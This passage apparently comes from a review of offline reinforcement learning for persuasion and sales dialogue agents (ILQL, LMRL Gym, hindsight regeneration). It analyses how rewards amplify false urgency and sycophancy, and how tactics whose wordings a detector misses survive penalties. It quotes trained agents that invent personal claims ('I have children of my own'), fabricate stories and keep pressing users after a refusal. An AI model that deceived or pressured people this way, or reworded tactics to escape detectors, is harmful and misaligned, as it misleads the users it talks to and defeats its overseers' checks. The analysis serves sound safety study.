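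The scores are suspiciously uniform. Their reported spread is zero, so every comment from the upvote agents must have received the same middle score. A mixture of harmless and highly toxic comments could also average −5, but the scores would vary. An agent that repeated nearly the same comment in every conversation would be expected to get identical scores. If so, the −5.00 would largely reflect how the filter scored one phrase, and would not reliably estimate how much toxicity a reward for upvotes produces. The 0.0 could likewise come from an agent that repeated one safe phrase. Jaques and colleagues' bots had also become repetitive when trained on rewards from a limited set of logs.

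The filter made mistakes. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names* that it had given its most severe label to a harmless passage about whether the words for mouse, bird, deer and sheep are the same in Japanese and English. The filter's confidence was just above the cut-off of about 70%. One example doesn't give an error rate, but an agent that writes the same phrase over and over would keep triggering any mistake the filter made about it.

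Even with these doubts, the contrast between the two rewards is hard to explain by the data, since both kinds of agent used the same data. The contrast isn't evidence about flattery, though, because the filter doesn't detect flattery and would give a polite, encouraging lie a score of 0.

### What the experiments leave out

Snell and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, while the Qwen model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to bargain has about 8 billion. A larger model gains more knowledge and rhetorical skill from pretraining, so the same reward could bring out tactics that GPT-2 small could not have produced.

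None of the experiments involved bargaining or persuasion. The person answering questions about a picture has no reason to resist, and the asker gains nothing by misleading them. The researchers did not measure whether ILQL affected deception, pressure or flattery. Later researchers used ILQL to train persuasion agents.

### ILQL compared with simpler methods

*LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of test tasks for language agents, compared ILQL with three simpler offline methods. Two were supervised fine-tuning and its filtered version. The third, Monte Carlo learning, trains Q to predict the reward that each recorded conversation went on to earn:

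L_MC = E_D[ ( Q(h, a) − G )² ]

Here G is the return from that token onward. The method never uses its own estimate of V as a target, so it takes only one step of improvement. The table gives results for six of the tasks, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 is the average in the training data and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
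| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, with position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Maze, with position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL won clearly in the mazes and narrowly in Wordle, a word-guessing game with coloured hints. These tasks have short, rigid messages, and their training data mixes good and bad play, which a learner can recombine. In the three tasks with ordinary conversation, the simpler Monte Carlo method did better.

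Car Dealer is the closest of these tasks to a real sale. Language models wrote both sides of its roughly 19,000 training conversations, in which the dealer tries to sell a car at a high price. ILQL scored 46.3, slightly above plain fine-tuning but below both filtered fine-tuning and the average of its own training data. Snell and Levine worked on both ILQL and the benchmark, so they had no obvious motive to make ILQL look weak.

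*LMRL Gym* suggests that methods like ILQL may be harder to scale to complex text. One likely reason is that the reward in a sale comes at the end, and ILQL passes it back through a long chain of tokens, one at a time, with each estimate depending on the next. A conversation of 16 seller messages with 20 words each has more than 300 steps, and an error at any of them affects the ones before it. Monte Carlo learning uses the final result directly at every step. It can't plan for a better continuation than the speakers usually achieved, but in these conversations ILQL's planning apparently did more harm than good. This weakens the case that a bargaining agent trained with ILQL would discover an elaborate new strategy by recombination, whether honest or not.

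The benchmark also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the tasks, with a few examples and no further training. GPT-4 scored 53.5 on Car Dealer, above ILQL, and 95.7 on Twenty Questions, above every trained agent. The trained agents used versions of GPT-2, so this is partly a comparison of model size. General-purpose models have also improved greatly since 2023.

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) offers another explanation for ILQL's trouble with language. A pretrained model outputs probabilities, not Q-values, so ILQL has to add new output layers and train them from random weights. These layers use the model's internal representation of the text but not its learned next-word probabilities. ILQL uses those probabilities when it generates text, but it has to learn its value estimates without them.

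Q-SFT trains the model's token probabilities to represent values. It assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of each recorded token towards 1, whereas Q-SFT pushes it towards the token's estimated value, for instance 0.6, and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the rest of the vocabulary. In theory, the learned probability never exceeds the token's true value under the best policy, and never falls below that value multiplied by the token's frequency in the data. This keeps the estimates conservative, much as ILQL's conservative term does.

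The results fit the explanation fairly well. In Wordle, Hong and colleagues started every model from random weights, so there was no pretrained knowledge to lose. ILQL and Q-SFT scored almost the same, at −2.08 and −2.11, while fine-tuning scored −3.81. In Twenty Questions, where pretraining helps and each wrong guess loses a point, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and fine-tuning −17.3. Q-SFT's lead grew when the researchers cut the Twenty Questions data to a tenth and used larger versions of GPT-2. On simulated household chores with pictures, ILQL did worse than fine-tuning on four of the six kinds of chore.

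### Later use of the method

Researchers still use ILQL, though usually as one component or as a baseline. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of two offline methods for training agents on a mixture of real and machine-written conversations. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the expectile but estimates the value of whole utterances instead of tokens, which shortens the chain of estimates. *Best-of-Q* (2026) uses Kostrikov and colleagues' original implicit Q-learning to rank the actions that a model proposes, much as CHAI ranked its sentences. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem as Q-SFT, but for online training, and also builds its Q-values from the model's probabilities. *DiPS* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning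 to choose a persuasion policy at each turn in conversations that urge people to evacuate.

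## When value learning makes a tactic more or less common

Suppose a buyer asks for a day to think about the television. The seller can honestly say it is still for sale, or falsely claim that somebody else is coming for it tonight. In the transcripts, 90% of sellers gave the honest reply and 10% used false urgency. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each reply also counts as a single choice here, whereas ILQL chooses token by token.

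ILQL multiplies each reply's probability under the fine-tuned model by e^(β(Q − V)). Dividing the result for one reply by the result for the other gives the odds of false urgency:

P(urgency) / P(honest) = (0.10 / 0.90) · e^(β(Q_urgency − V)) / e^(β(Q_honest − V)) = (1/9) · e^(β(Q_urgency − Q_honest))

V cancels, so the odds between two replies depend only on how often sellers used each one, on β, and on the gap between their Q-values. If urgency's Q-value is one point higher, which is a tenth of the list price under CHAI's reward, its share rises from 10% to 23% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 4. If it is one point lower, its share falls to 4% at β = 1 and to 0.2% at β = 4. A higher β also magnifies errors in the Q-values. At β = 4, overrating urgency by half a point multiplies its odds by 7.4.

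The change is more abrupt if the agent always sends the most likely reply, as Snell and colleagues had their agents do with each token in every task except Reddit. The agent then always uses urgency if β times the gap exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and otherwise never does. With a one-point gap, it would never use urgency at β = 2 and would always use it at β = 3.

Snell and colleagues measured the effect of β on Reddit comments, using a reward of 0 for harmless comments and −10 for toxic ones. The fine-tuned model averaged −3.51, while ILQL averaged −2.15 at β = 1, −0.47 at β = 4 and 0.00 at β = 32. Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic filter, calling 43 of 159 comments from the fine-tuned model toxic, compared with 4 of 164 from ILQL at β = 4 and none of 164 at β = 32. The comments also became less varied. People found the β = 4 comments more diverse than those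 at β = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. A high β would likewise make a rewarded habit nearly universal.

### When the average misleads

So far every urgent reply has had the same value, but some wordings will work better than others. Suppose honest replies are worth 7 points, nine in ten urgent replies are worth 6.5, and the tenth, a more convincing one, is worth 8. Urgent replies then average 6.65 points, less than honest ones. At β = 1 the share of urgent replies falls to about 8%. At β = 4 it rises to 38%, and almost all of those urgent replies are the convincing version.

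*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that, for policies that reweight replies in this way, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among the replies that show it than among the rest. At low β, this amounts to comparing average rewards. At high β, a few replies with very high rewards can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common. The size of the change also depends on how often the original model shows the behaviour, because there is little to amplify if it almost never does.

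The paper tests the comparison of averages on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies per question, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the others. These changes were in the predicted direction, but the questions involved no selling and the rewards came from models of human preference.

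### Penalties and the detector's mistakes

A designer who wants less false urgency can subtract a penalty c from the reward whenever a detector flags it. Let r be the probability that the detector catches a false claim of urgency, and f the probability that it wrongly flags an honest reply. On average, urgency loses cr and honesty loses cf, so the one-point gap becomes

1 − c(r − f)

With c = 1.5, no false alarms and r = 0.8, the gap is −0.2, and the share of urgency at β = 4 is about 5%. With r = 0.5, the gap is +0.25 and the share is 23%, more than double the sellers' own rate, even though the penalty for being caught exceeds the profit from the lie.

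The break-even penalty c is the gap in value between false and honest replies divided by r − f, where r is the share of false claims the detector catches and f is the share of honest replies it flags. For a gap of 1 point, and a detector that flags no honest replies, c is 1.25 points if the detector catches 80% of false claims and 2 points if it catches half. If the first detector also flags a fifth of honest replies, c rises to 1.67 points. A detector that flags honest replies as often as false ones can't reduce urgency, however large the penalty.

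A penalty that only breaks even returns the agent to the sellers' 10% rate of urgency. The penalty must be about 2 points to bring that rate below 1% at β = 4, with r = 0.8 and no false alarms.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops a behaviour from becoming more common when the detector is perfect. This penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of e^(β × reward), divided by β. When all urgent replies have the same value, the penalty equals the gap. In the example with one convincing version, it is 0.43 points at β = 4, so the designer needs a penalty even though urgency earns less than honesty on average.

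These calculations assume that every false claim is equally likely to be detected. In practice, a detector may always catch "another buyer is coming tonight" and always miss "I can't promise it will be here tomorrow". The table compares the two cases at β = 4 with a penalty of 1.5 and no false alarms.

| False urgency caught in the logs | Agent's use if misses are random | Agent's use if the same wordings always escape |
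| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 55% |
| 50% | 23% | 75% |

In the second row, the wordings that the detector misses make up only 2% of the sellers' replies. They keep their full one-point advantage, so training multiplies their odds relative to honesty by about 55, while the wordings that the detector catches nearly disappear. A larger penalty would barely change the 55%, because it never applies to the wordings that the detector misses. The penalty would also seem to work very well, since the detector would flag almost nothing the agent wrote. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a similar warning about detecting agreement, where a detector has to recognise support that a reply only implies.

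In the picture-question experiment, the narrow penalty's misses were closer to random. That penalty caught only "yes" and "no", while the stricter one searched each answer for a list of words such as "not", "maybe" and "appears". The stricter penalty deducted 2 points for each match, so the scores give a rough count of the answers that only it caught. The agent trained without either penalty gave about 1.9 of these answers per conversation, and the agent trained with the narrow penalty gave about 1.3. The narrow penalty therefore seems to have also reduced the answers it missed.

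This is probably because the agent chose the question but not the answer. The same question might get "no" from one person and "not that I can see" from another, so the agent prevented both answers by avoiding the question. A seller who uses false urgency chooses the wording, so they can change it to avoid detection and keep using the tactic.

The stricter penalty also produces false alarms. One agent asked the colour of a kite and was told "it's hard to tell, but it looks black". The answer is informative, but it contains "tell" and "looks", which are both on the list. A detector for pressure could similarly flag a seller who truthfully mentions another buyer.

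### Useless tactics that look profitable

The one-point gap may itself be an error. Suppose that eager buyers buy 80% of the time and hesitant buyers 20% of the time, whatever the seller says. Sellers can often sense who is eager and like to hurry those buyers along, so 75% of the urgent replies go to eager buyers, compared with 40% of the honest ones. The success rates in the logs are then:

- after urgency: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%
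- after honesty: 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 20% = 44%

Urgency looks 21 percentage points better, although it has no effect on any buyer. If a sale earns 10 points, the apparent gap is 2.1 points, and at β = 1 the share of urgency rises from 10% to 48%. An agent that used urgency with everyone would have a predicted sales rate of 65% but an actual rate of about 46%, the same as before. Conversely, a tactic looks worse than it is if sellers save it for hesitant buyers, which may be why guilt seemed to do so badly in the donation dialogues.

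Statisticians call this confounding, and collecting more logs of the same kind does not correct it. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) explains why with two imaginary worlds that produce identical data but have different best actions. The television logs also fit two such worlds equally well, however many transcripts are collected. In one, all buyers are alike and urgency causes sales to rise from 44% to 65%. In the other, there are two kinds of buyer and urgency has no effect.

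The error disappears if the transcript shows what the seller reacted to. If an eager buyer has written "I can collect it today", a method that conditions on the whole conversation, as ILQL does, can compare urgent and honest replies to buyers who wrote something similar. Both kinds of reply would lead to a sale 80% of the time. If only half of the eager buyers wrote something like this, the error would vanish for them but would still be 21 points for everyone else. Even if nine in ten did, it would be about 10 points for the rest.

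How serious the problem is therefore depends on where the transcripts come from. The crowd workers who haggled over Craigslist items were strangers typing to each other, so everything a seller knew about the buyer is in the text. A network could still overlook a subtle clue, and the sellers' own traits could skew its estimates, since those who used urgency might also have bargained harder later. Transcripts of telephone or shop sales are riskier, because the seller heard the customer's voice or knew the customer from earlier visits. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) identifies this as a central difficulty, because the people who made the recorded decisions may have known something the data omits. According to the paper, most earlier guarantees assume that hidden factors are "memoryless", meaning they do not persist from one step to the next. A buyer's eagerness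 usually violates this assumption, because it lasts for the whole conversation.

There is evidence of such errors in real conversations. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, which supports people in distress by text message. Conversations in which the counsellor used more positive language received better ratings. But people who are easier to help may both draw more positive replies and give better ratings.

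To separate the effect of counsellors' habits from that of circumstances, Zhang and colleagues measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the results in the other half. They also compared only counsellors who worked the same shifts, because the service assigned people to counsellors at random within a shift. Circumstances explained most of the link between positive language and good outcomes, but writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words still seemed to improve ratings.

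A company that assigns customers to its sellers at random could make the same comparison for urgency. It would learn whether sellers who often use urgency do better, but not whether urgency is the reason, since those sellers may differ in other ways. A more direct test would have a computer suggest an urgency line to sellers at random moments. Economists call such a suggestion an instrument, because it changes how often sellers use the tactic without otherwise affecting the sale. The suggested lines would have to be true, or the test would deceive buyers.

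Several methods try to correct confounding within offline reinforcement learning:

- *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions the policy on a proxy, an observable signal correlated with the hidden factor. In its simulated tests, the advantage over a standard policy grew as the confounding became stronger.
- Pace and colleagues train several models that all fit the data but make different assumptions about the hidden factor, and lower the value of actions on which the models disagree. They tested this on medical data. It would make an agent wary of urgency in the television example, but equally wary if urgency really worked.
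- Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine instruments and proxies from several datasets, none of which would be enough alone. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about which variables affect which, and their experiments are numerical.

None of these three tests used sales or persuasion transcripts. Suitable instruments or proxies are hard to find for conversations, because researchers seldom record why a speaker chose one reply over another.

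### Costs that arrive after the conversation

Even a correct estimate of how urgency affects sales can leave out most of the harm, because the reward in these datasets is set when the conversation ends. It doesn't change if the buyer regrets the purchase a day later, returns the television, complains, or stops trusting the seller.

Even if urgency in the original example really does earn one point more at the time of the sale, returns can make honesty more profitable. If 5% of conversations with an honest reply and 20% of those with false urgency lead to a return, and each return costs the seller 10 points, the expected cost of returns is 0.5 points after honesty and 2 points after urgency. Urgency then earns 0.5 points less than honesty overall (1 − 1.5 = −0.5). At β = 4, an agent trained on the price alone would use urgency 86% of the time, while one trained on the price minus the cost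 of returns would use it 1.5% of the time. At 10 points per return, honesty is more profitable whenever urgency raises the return rate by more than 10 percentage points.

ILQL could learn from this cost without any changes if the company waited for the returns period to end and then subtracted the cost from the conversation's reward. The role-play datasets can't be corrected this way because no goods changed hands. The campsite task does include the partner's rating of the speaker, which reflects some of the resentment, but the partner gives it only minutes after the deal.

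Complaints and regret are harder to record than returns because many people never report them, and an unreported complaint has the same effect on training as a lie the detector misses. At the crisis service, only 29% of conversations received a rating. Suppose the extra loss of 1.5 points came from complaints instead, and the company recorded only 29% of them. The measured gap would be 1 − 0.29 × 1.5, or about +0.57, and the agent would use urgency about half the time at β = 4.

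Even perfect company records would miss some harms. A buyer who overpaid because of an imaginary rival buyer, and never found out, costs the seller nothing. A buyer who did find out might distrust every seller on the website, which would mostly reduce other sellers' sales. The designer has to include the buyer's interests in the reward for an agent to take these harms into account, for instance by penalising false claims whether or not anyone complains.

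### Tactics that nobody in the logs used

Cleaning the transcripts would solve the problem, at least in the two-reply example. If no seller had ever used false urgency, its starting probability would be zero, and zero multiplied by any e^(β × gap) is still zero, so the agent couldn't learn the tactic.

A language model, however, gives some probability to almost every sentence, including many it knows only from pretraining. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces false urgency once in 10,000 replies. At β = 4, a one-point advantage raises this rate to about one in 180, and a two-point advantage raises it to 23%. No transcript shows what the tactic earns, so its Q-value is a guess based on similar replies, and an error of two points is quite possible.

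ILQL's conservative term is meant to lower the value estimates of tokens that have little support in the transcripts. Snell and colleagues found that removing the least likely tokens before choosing one often works too. This gives every token below the cut-off zero probability, but a lie can still get through because it can consist entirely of common words.

Their results suggest that the agent depends heavily on these safeguards. At β = ∞, the agent ignores the fine-tuned model and always picks the token with the highest Q-value. This setting gave the best score with the narrow penalty in the picture-question task, where the conservative term had a weight of 1, but the agent lost every game of Wordle, where the weight was only 0.0001. The tasks differ in other ways, but this is what we would expect if unrecorded tokens had arbitrary Q-values.

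An agent can also combine harmless moves from different conversations into a harmful tactic. Suppose one seller asks buyers when they need the television, to arrange delivery. Another, who is moving house, truthfully says that buyers must collect their purchase today. An agent could learn to ask about the buyer's deadline and then invent a matching one. Neither seller pressured or misled anyone, so a filter that checked their messages one at a time would find nothing to remove. Whether agents actually build new strategies this way has to be tested by experiment, and several such experiments used invented or rewritten conversations.

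The second seller's sentence could also mislead buyers on its own. Like the campers' mentions of their children, it becomes false when an agent repeats it, so rewarding sales could teach an agent to deceive even if every seller in the logs was honest.

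## Training on invented and rewritten conversations (2023 to 2025)

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent to influence a human partner in a video game set in a shared kitchen, where the players do not speak. This study provides the clearest evidence that an agent can combine recorded moves into a new tactic. When the same researchers later studied conversation, they had language models write new conversations or improve recorded ones, because human transcripts contain few examples of skilled persuasion.

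### Steering a partner in a cooking game

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two players carry onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. At each step a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or use whatever is in front of them. The researchers recorded 20 games in which pairs of people played normally, and five more in which one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients onto counters without the other knowing about the bonus.

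They then changed the reward so that a soup earned double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. They recalculated the rewards of the recorded games under the new rules and trained the agent with conservative Q-learning.

In the first kitchen, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter beside its partner and then fetch ingredients. In the paper's example, the partner drops an onion, takes the plate and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found that nobody had used this tactic, though they did find parts of it. For example, one player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. If other players picked up nearby plates, value learning could combine the two moves, because both involve a plate on a counter within reach.

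Ten people played with the trained agents, for 30 short games per method in each kitchen. The offline reinforcement learning agent outscored one that imitated all the recorded games, one that imitated only the best ten, and one that had practised in a simulator.

In a second experiment, one player in each recorded pair knew that tomato soups earned double, while the other knew only that they were missing some information. The recordings could therefore include deliberate attempts at influence. The researchers trained an agent that also estimated its partner's current plan from recent moves. The agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner turned towards the tomatoes, then went back to work. When the researchers replaced the human with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the better agents had gained their advantage by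 changing what people did rather than simply cooking faster.

Blocking the onions resembles pressure because it changes a person's behaviour without giving them a reason. It may be harmless in a game where both players want a high score. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability can hurt people if the agent has the wrong objective, citing recommender systems that waste users' time.

The result does not transfer easily to language. The cooking agent had six actions, while a dialogue agent can write any sentence. A plate on a counter also looks the same whoever put it there, whereas a buyer's reaction to an offer can depend on what came before it. The game has no statements that could be false, so it can't be used to test whether recombination produces lies. The evidence is still clearer than any from dialogue in one respect, because the cooking agent was not built on a language model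 and its new tactic can't have come from pretraining text. Hong and colleagues leave dialogue for future work.

### Conversations invented by a language model

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used no human transcripts in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to list types of customer, such as a traveller on a tight budget. GPT-3.5 then wrote whole conversations between an agent and a customer, given the customer's type and whether the agent would succeed. It also revised the conversations so that customers revealed their wishes gradually and ended in a mood that fitted the outcome. The team generated 50,000 conversations for each task and used ILQL to train a much smaller GPT-2 model on them.

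Persuasion comes up in the introduction, but the experiments cover teaching ideas from machine learning and recommending holiday activities. Twelve people compared the trained agent with GPT-3.5 playing the same role. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction with teaching was 4.2 for the trained agent and 2.4 for GPT-3.5. For holiday recommendations, the scores were 4.1 and 3.5. They preferred an agent that asked one easy question at a time to one that sent a questionnaire.

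A sale in a human transcript shows that somebody bought something after hearing the seller's words. In these conversations, the outcome came first and GPT-3.5 wrote events to match it, so the Q-values estimate what GPT-3.5 associates with success. If GPT-3.5 associates urgency with sales, the agent will learn that urgency leads to sales, even though no real customer bought anything.

One published example shows how this could reward an ungrounded claim. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a conversation in which a travel agent fails to please a customer with a small budget. GPT-3.5 instead wrote one in which the agent offers a food tour of Paris for $150 and the customer accepts. It then revised the ending so that the agent says every food tour is over budget and the customer leaves. Neither claim had any basis, because the researchers' list of activities contains no prices. An agent trained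 on many pairs of endings like these would learn to claim that it had something cheap. Users rated how well the agent did its task, how natural it was, how well it asked questions and how satisfied they were, but not whether its claims were true.

The trained agent did respond well to one customer's reluctance. It had suggested a luxury shopping tour, and when the customer worried about the cost, it recommended local markets instead. Two agents that imitated the same invented conversations only promised to keep the budget in mind. The trained agent was rewarded for customer satisfaction, so it had no incentive to push the expensive tour. A travel company that rewarded its agent for the price of the booking would create that incentive.

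### A car dealer who repeats the price

*LMRL Gym* used invented conversations for its one bargaining task, Car Dealer, in which ILQL scored below the average of its training data. The language models played three kinds of dealer: one who loves giving discounts, one who talks at length about the car's features, and one who says little. The buyers love discounts, want many features or are impatient. Each dealer sells well to one kind of buyer and often fails with the others, so a good agent should work out which kind of buyer it is talking to.

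In one printed conversation, a buyer with a limit of $10,000 asks for a Honda, and the dealer quotes $15,000. The buyer objects four times. Each time the dealer acknowledges the objection or thanks the buyer, then pressures them by repeating the price. After hearing the price for the fifth time, the buyer says, "Fine, I'll pay $15,000."

No human salesperson used this tactic in the data. The dealer's manner probably came from the designers, who described the terse dealer in another example as never giving discounts and never talking about features. The language model then had the buyer give in. Lewis and colleagues had found that simulated partners give in to repeated demands more readily than people do. Training on this conversation would reward the dealer's repetition because it ended in a sale at 50% over the buyer's limit. The tests might reward it too, since another language model plays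 the buyer.

The same approach sometimes fails in the data. In another example, a terse dealer refuses to lower the price of a $95,000 car for a buyer with $90,000 and loses the sale. Only 53% of the training conversations end in a purchase. Whether repetition works on average depends on how often the invented buyers give in, and nobody has published that figure.

Some of the invented dealers also make unsupported claims. One assures a buyer that a used Tesla's previous owner "took great care of it", but the printed instructions give only the dealer's and buyer's manner, the preferred brand and features, and the budget. *LMRL Gym* acknowledges that such research could lead to manipulation, and says its datasets and rewards were designed to prioritise fairness. Its Car Dealer scores measure the reward the agent earned, not how it treated the buyer.

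### Rewriting the appeals for donations

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, changed real conversations, using the 1,017 appeals for Save the Children that Wang and colleagues had collected. Their four-step method is based on the idea that a language model may not identify the best thing to say during a conversation, but can often identify a missed opportunity when given the ending.

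First, GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks three lines where the persuader could have done better, and writes a replacement for each. The program chooses one of the three at random. In the printed example, the persuader had mentioned children living in war zones. GPT-3.5 recommended a specific story and supplied one about a Syrian boy named Ahmad, who can now go to school safely thanks to donors. Its suggestions for the other two lines were to ask for just $1, on the grounds that many donors start there, and to add "a sense of urgency".

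Second, another copy of GPT-3.5 continues the conversation from the new line, writing both speakers' lines. The researchers fine-tuned this copy on 100 of the human dialogues because ordinary language models wrote overly agreeable donors. They sometimes used a version trained on the least successful quarter of the dialogues to produce donors harder to persuade. In the example, the request for $1 replaces the persuader's line, and the invented donor promises to give after finishing the task.

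Third, GPT-3.5 discards new conversations without a clear decision and scores the rest by the amount the donor agreed to give, which is $1 in the example. Fourth, the researchers add the new conversations to the human ones until the dataset is five times its original size, then use ILQL to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the combined set.

The score in the third step counts promises to donate, but many people in the original study did not keep theirs. An invented donor has no money to give, so the training treats a sincere promise the same as one made to end the conversation.

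The first step introduces tactics that the human persuader did not use. GPT-3.5 wrote about a boy named Ahmad without having any facts about such a boy. It probably advised creating urgency partly because it had been given the role of an expert in persuading people to donate. In a second experiment, on emotional support, the researchers gave it the role of a mentor to supporters, and it objected to a supporter's line because the line could create "a sense of urgency" and add to the other person's stress.

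Both this study and the one on imagined conversations list a value of 0 for α in ILQL. In Snell and colleagues' notation, α is the weight of the conservative term, which protects against overrating words. If α means the same here, the agents trained without that term and would have depended more on the fine-tuned model to keep unsupported sentences improbable.

### What people and simulated donors gave

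Fifteen people talked to the agents and could donate up to $2, keeping the rest. Hong and colleagues also ran 400 conversations per agent with GPT-3.5 playing donors who were philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical. The table gives the average donation and its standard deviation.

| Agent | People | Simulated donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, told to choose a strategy | $0.51 ± 0.40 | $0.40 ± 0.22 |
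| GPT-3.5, with a search over strategies | $0.42 ± 0.45 | $0.35 ± 0.18 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on human dialogues | $0.31 ± 0.45 | $0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on rewritten dialogues | $0.35 ± 0.52 | $0.51 ± 0.24 |
| ILQL on wholly invented dialogues | $0.52 ± 0.62 | $0.64 ± 0.21 |
| ILQL on human and rewritten dialogues | $0.57 ± 0.75 | $0.85 ± 0.27 |

The agent trained with the full method came first in both tests, but the human result is weak. The standard deviation of the donations is larger than their average, which suggests that many people gave little or nothing and some gave a lot. According to the paper, each person talked to every agent three times and had nine conversations in total, but three conversations with each of six agents would make 18. If each agent had 45 conversations, the margin of error on the 26-cent lead over filtered fine-tuning would be about 26 cents.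 If each person had only nine conversations, each agent had 22 or 23, and the margin would be wider. The leads of five and six cents over the next two agents could easily be due to chance.

Chance can't explain the agent's results with simulated donors, where it led filtered fine-tuning by 43 cents. However, GPT-3.5 played these donors, and it had also suggested the better lines, continued the conversations and scored them. It produced about four-fifths of the training conversations. The agent may have learned what persuades GPT-3.5, which may differ from what persuades people.

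The simulated results help separate the effect of the rewritten data from that of value learning. Imitating the best rewritten dialogues raised donations by nine cents over imitating the best human ones, and using ILQL on the human and rewritten dialogues raised them by another 34 cents. The researchers did not train an ILQL agent on the human dialogues alone, so the study can't show how well offline reinforcement learning would have worked without GPT-3.5's rewrites.

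### False claims in the printed conversations

The paper includes three donation conversations with the ILQL agent trained on human and rewritten dialogues. In one, a user declines to hear about the charity because they have little time and their own children to worry about. The agent replies, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them suffer," then describes children dying of cholera and suggests that people should feel compelled to help these children as if they were their own. Hong and colleagues present this conversation as an example of an agent adapting its appeal to the user.

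The claim is false, and the agent uses it to present the user's reason for refusing as a reason to donate. The wording could have come from the human persuaders, some of whom talked about their own lives, from GPT-3.5's rewriting, or from LLaMA's pretraining. A count of similar claims in the human and rewritten dialogues would help narrow this down, but the paper doesn't include one.

The emotional-support experiment shows more clearly one way the agent may have learned to make false claims. The trained agent told a stressed user, "What helps me is talking to friends and family." One of the printed training examples contains a similar falsehood. A person asks whether the supporter knows any free counsellors, and the supporter answers, "I do! I'm one myself." GPT-3.5 wrote that answer after taking over from the human supporter. It then judged that the conversation had reduced the person's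 distress from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale, so the false claim was part of a conversation that earned a good reward.

Stories about individual children also seem to come from the language models. The ILQL agent trained on wholly invented dialogues told a user about a little girl named Maria who lived amid conflict. The agent that imitated rewritten dialogues also told a story about a Maria, then one about a Maya. The ILQL agent had not been trained on the donation transcripts, so its story about Maria must have come from GPT-3.5's conversations or from pretraining.

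The agent trained with the full method also made a false statement that did not help its appeal. It told a user that Save the Children had helped "more than 155 children worldwide" in the previous year, probably leaving out the word "million", which made the charity look tiny. Hong and colleagues suggest reducing such inventions by having the agent look up facts, as other researchers' persuasive agents do. Looking up facts about Save the Children would help the agent describe the charity's record, but it would not address the agent's invented claims about its own family.

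### After the user says no

In another of the three conversations, a user who knows the charity says they have no interest in helping. The agent says it understands their hesitation, but adds that every dollar makes a difference. The user calls donations a waste of money. The agent concedes that some charities spend badly, then insists that Save the Children "truly makes a difference". Hong and colleagues call this a polite and intelligent way to address the user's doubts.

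The researchers are more critical of agents that only imitated successful conversations, and found some of these agents "overly aggressive" after a refusal. After the response "Nope, but thanks anyway," the agent fine-tuned on the best human dialogues said that the charity spends over 85% of its funding directly on children, asked for just $1, and added, "Surely that isn't too much to ask?"

That last question appeals to guilt, and the researchers understandably disliked it. But this agent had at least given the user a new fact and made a smaller request. The ILQL agent was more polite, but it answered a flat refusal without giving any new reason. If pressure includes persisting without a better reason, both agents applied it. People might well prefer the polite version, or they might find it more tiresome because it is harder to object to.

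A user can have doubts without refusing. In the third conversation, someone says "maybe" and asks how they can know that their money won't be wasted. The agent answers that about 87% of every dollar goes to programmes for children. Answering a direct question truthfully is not pressure, but it is pressure to carry on as if the person had asked for more information after they have clearly declined.

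Users rated how natural and relevant the agents' messages were, and the researchers recorded donations. Nobody rated whether users felt pushed, so the training's effect on pressure is unmeasured. To measure it, raters could mark each refusal and check whether the agent or human persuader then stops asking, gives a new reason, repeats an old one or tries to make the user feel guilty. Users could also report how they felt about being asked again.

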